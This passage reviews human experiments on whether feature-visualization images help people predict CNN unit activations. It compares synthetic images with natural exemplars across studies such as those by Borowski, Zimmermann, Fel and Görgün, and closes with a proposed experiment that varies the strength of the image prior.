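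The first experiment also shows that ratings of how intuitive synthetic images are can underestimate how useful the images are for prediction. Before it began, participants rated how intuitive the synthetic images for three channels were as an explanation of photographs that activate the same channels. The ratings varied greatly and were neutral on average, yet the same people then predicted well from synthetic images of other channels.

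Results also varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with natural exemplars and nine were right with synthetic images. For another, the numbers were reversed. With ten answers per channel and 45 channels, chance could produce some reversals, but they are still a reason to look at both kinds of image.

### Why natural exemplars can win without showing causes

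The test photographs came from the same collection as the natural exemplars. For each channel, the strongly activating test photograph ranked between 91st and 110th in activation among 50,000, and the exemplars came from the same top 110. A participant could therefore succeed by picking the photograph that looked more like the exemplars, without knowing what the channel responds to.

In the mower example, where mowers and grass have a correlation of 0.8, a participant can choose the right photograph without knowing what the unit detects. Suppose the participant sees exemplars of mowers on lawns and wrongly concludes that the unit detects grass. If one test photograph is two standard deviations above average in mower and the other is two below, the first will contain more grass more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the participant will almost always choose correctly.

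Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. They replied that explanations of a network are mainly meant to explain its behavior on natural inputs, and that advocates of synthetic images claim these show more precisely what a unit responds to. The reply is convincing if the aim is to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but it does not address cases where things that usually occur together appear separately, which is where synthetic images are supposed to be most useful.

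The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. Stopping the ascent early removed this difference, but with this fairly weak prior, the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A better test of causes is to change one part of a photograph and ask what happens to the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, did this with 18 channels of GoogLeNet:

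1. Take a photograph that strongly activates the channel.
2. Make two copies and cover a square region in each, with sides 40 percent as long as the image's. In one copy, the square is where it lowers the activation most, and in the other where it lowers it least.
3. Show a participant both copies, along with nine images that strongly activate the channel.
4. Ask which copy activates the channel more.

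Someone who thought the mower unit detected grass would tend to wrongly choose the copy with the mower covered and the grass visible. The squares had little effect on the network's overall processing. For 97.8 percent of the photographs, its top five predictions before and after covering overlapped.

Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions. They were right 67 percent of the time with synthetic images and 60 percent with no images. Natural exemplars, a mixture of both kinds, and partly blurred exemplars all gave 66 to 67 percent. All four kinds of image were significantly better than none, but did not differ significantly from each other. Two simple rules that use no images of the unit, one of which is to choose the copy whose main object is less covered, reached 63 percent.

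In the same paper, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier two-photograph test online, with 130 people per condition. The table combines the results of the two papers:

| Test | Participants | Synthetic images | Natural exemplars | No images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Two photographs, second experiment, nine images of each kind | 23 | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
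| Two photographs, online | 130 per condition | 65% | 84% | Not tested |
| One photograph, two covered regions, online | 50 per condition | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The advantage of natural exemplars over synthetic images disappeared when participants had to decide which part of a photograph mattered, as we would expect if much of that advantage came from overall resemblance. But synthetic images did not gain an advantage, even though the main argument for making them is that they help separate what causes a feature to activate from what merely accompanies the cause.

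The test may also have been too insensitive to show a difference. In the blurred exemplars, only the most important patch was sharp, which showed participants the part of each photograph that mattered, but they still did no better. A square of fixed size may cover the relevant part badly, and some channels seemed to respond to nothing that people could name. The two authors who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the recruits. Each condition had 900 answers. Even if all of them were independent, that is only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 6 points or more, so a smaller advantage for either kind of image could have gone unnoticed.

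### Newer and larger networks

These experiments all used GoogLeNet, for which researchers had developed and tuned the visualization method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the two-photograph test to nine networks and 767 units. More than 1,900 people took part online. The networks differed in size, design and training method, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images.

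Participants shown natural exemplars were right about 80 percent of the time, with little difference between networks. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and vision transformers, than on GoogLeNet. Natural exemplars helped more than synthetic images for every network that had both. The vision transformers had no synthetic images because Zimmermann and colleagues found no method of generating them that they considered justified.

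With synthetic images, people's accuracy tended to be lower for networks that classify better. This could mean that units in these networks are harder to visualize, or that a method developed for GoogLeNet works less well on them. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the term that makes the images differ from each other, so that the images activated the units to a comparable degree, but they left the rest of the method unchanged.

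People predicted unit responses from synthetic images significantly better for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one. Adversarial training therefore makes visualizations more useful for prediction as well as more readable. But it also changes the units, so the result does not show that a stronger prior would make images of the ordinary network more informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues then ran a harder version of the test on two networks, using less extreme photographs. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with natural exemplars. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than almost all others, so the easier test greatly overstates how well people understand a unit's ordinary behavior.

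The reference images may have been irrelevant to the harder test, because the extreme photographs could show different things from the slightly weaker ones. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the two sets of activations can overlap enough to form a single peak.

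### Prediction with MACO and VITAL

In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Fel and colleagues tested MACO by adapting the 2021 procedure. 174 people recruited online judged which of two images would activate a unit more. Each person saw images made by the method from *Feature Visualization*, MACO images with or without the transparency mask, or no visualizations. The units came from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Both the type of visualization and the network significantly affected the odds of a correct answer.

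This is a prediction study with the no-image control needed to support a claim of usefulness. But it has no condition with natural exemplars, so it can't show whether MACO overcomes the disadvantage that Borowski and colleagues found. MACO also differs from the older method in several ways, so a difference in accuracy between them can't be attributed to the strength of the prior alone.

Görgün and colleagues ran a similar test of VITAL with 42 participants, four class outputs and nine internal neurons of ResNet50. Participants predicted how covering part of an image would affect the unit and rated their confidence, with a maximum of 3:

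| Images | Class outputs, correct | Confidence | Internal neurons, correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | Not available | Not available |

The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class outputs and 126 for internal neurons. If those counts are right, VITAL leads MACO by three answers for class outputs and eight for internal neurons (120 against 112), while MACO leads the Fourier method by one and two. A lead of eight answers out of 126 would be a borderline result even if all the answers were independent, and those 126 answers came from only nine neurons.

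All these accuracies are far above the 67 percent from 2021, so the questions were probably easier. Görgün and colleagues report no results for participants who saw natural exemplars or no images. People might have answered many of the questions correctly just by assuming that the main object matters.

The perfect score for class outputs also shows a limit of prediction tests. VITAL's standard class images do not depend on the output unit. A participant who can tell from the image that the class is "ambulance" can guess that covering the ambulance will lower the activation more than covering the road, but the word "ambulance" might have worked just as well. Testing people who see only the class name would show how much the image adds.

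### Ratings of clarity

In a separate study, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to judge images in three ways:

- They rated how well an image reflected the name of its class, from 1 to 5.
- They rated how well the images for an internal neuron matched the photograph patches that activate it most, on the same scale.
- They described an image in their own words, without knowing its class. A language model then measured how close each description was to the class name.

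VITAL did best on all three. The free descriptions are the most convincing evidence, because participants had no name or photograph to suggest an answer. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. Even at the 5th percentile, it was about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

All three tasks measure how clear the images are, since participants never had to predict an activation. People can describe a recognizable ambulance well whether or not the output unit responds to every part of it. The comparison with photograph patches also favors VITAL, because VITAL uses such patches as references and MACO does not. We would therefore expect MACO's images to look less like the patches even if they showed the neuron's preferences accurately.

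To evaluate EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues collected ratings from four people and two AI models on a scale from 1 to 4. The human averages were 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. Individual raters differed widely, so with only four people, the exact averages depend heavily on who took part. EnergyDPS's lead of almost one point would be more convincing if each rater ranked the methods in the same order than if one or two generous raters produced it.

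These ratings also measure clarity. They support the claim that a diffusion prior makes images easier to interpret, though the MACO baseline may not be the published method. They do not show that the interpretations are correct. If the diffusion model put the same irrelevant lawn in every image for a feature, the lawn would look like a clear shared concept and could raise the rating. Adding AI raters doesn't solve this problem, because they judge the same images and have no more information about the unit.

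### Varying the prior while keeping the unit fixed

None of these experiments changes only the strength of the prior. A brief search found no prediction study from 2025 or 2026 that does so for a fixed set of units. The following design is an original proposal for such a study.

It first needs a way to vary the prior's strength without also changing the activation. Raising the weight of a single penalty lowers the activation, and for a linear unit it changes only the image's contrast. One solution is to blend a strong prior with a weak one. In the Gaussian case, with $C$ for the covariance of natural images and $I$ for the identity matrix, the penalty would be

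$$R_\gamma(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^{\top}\big(\gamma\, C^{-1} + (1-\gamma)\, I\big)\, x$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is plain L2 decay, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the full natural-image prior. For each value of $\gamma$, the experimenter adjusts the overall weight of the penalty until the image reaches the same activation. For the unit that responds only to mowers, the images then contain equal amounts of mower but different amounts of grass:

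| $\gamma$ | Mower | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

With a real network, one could blend the gradient of a diffusion prior with that of a simple penalty in the same way, and adjust the guidance strength to keep the activation constant. The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Choose about 60 units at random, and make nine images of each at all five values of $\gamma$. Use the average activation of the unit's natural exemplars as the target.
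2. Assign each participant to one of eight groups. Five groups see the images for one value of $\gamma$. The other three see natural exemplars, no images, or images made with the full prior for a different unit.
3. In half of the trials, show two ordinary photographs with clearly different activations, and ask which activates the unit more. Avoid the most extreme photographs.
4. In the other half, show edited photographs that separate things that usually occur together, such as a mower on concrete and a lawn with the mower removed. Choose the edits before making the visualizations, and run the edited photographs through the network to find the right answers.
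5. After the last trial, ask participants to rate how clear the images were.

Showing one group images for a different unit tests whether realistic pictures help people guess even when the pictures contain no information about the unit in question. The edited photographs matter most because they are the only trials in which someone who trusts the prior's associations will be wrong.

Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 75 percent would take about 1,250 independent answers per group. Fifty people per group with 40 trials each would give 2,000, which leaves some room for correlation between answers from the same person or about the same unit. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that 200,000 answers would cost about $25,000. At that rate, the 16,000 answers needed here would cost about $2,000, not counting the work of editing the photographs.

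If a strong prior only makes images more readable, accuracy should rise with $\gamma$ for both ordinary and edited photographs. If it also adds misleading content, accuracy should still rise for ordinary photographs, but for edited ones it should rise and then fall as the prior's associations mislead people. Ratings of clarity would probably rise in both cases.
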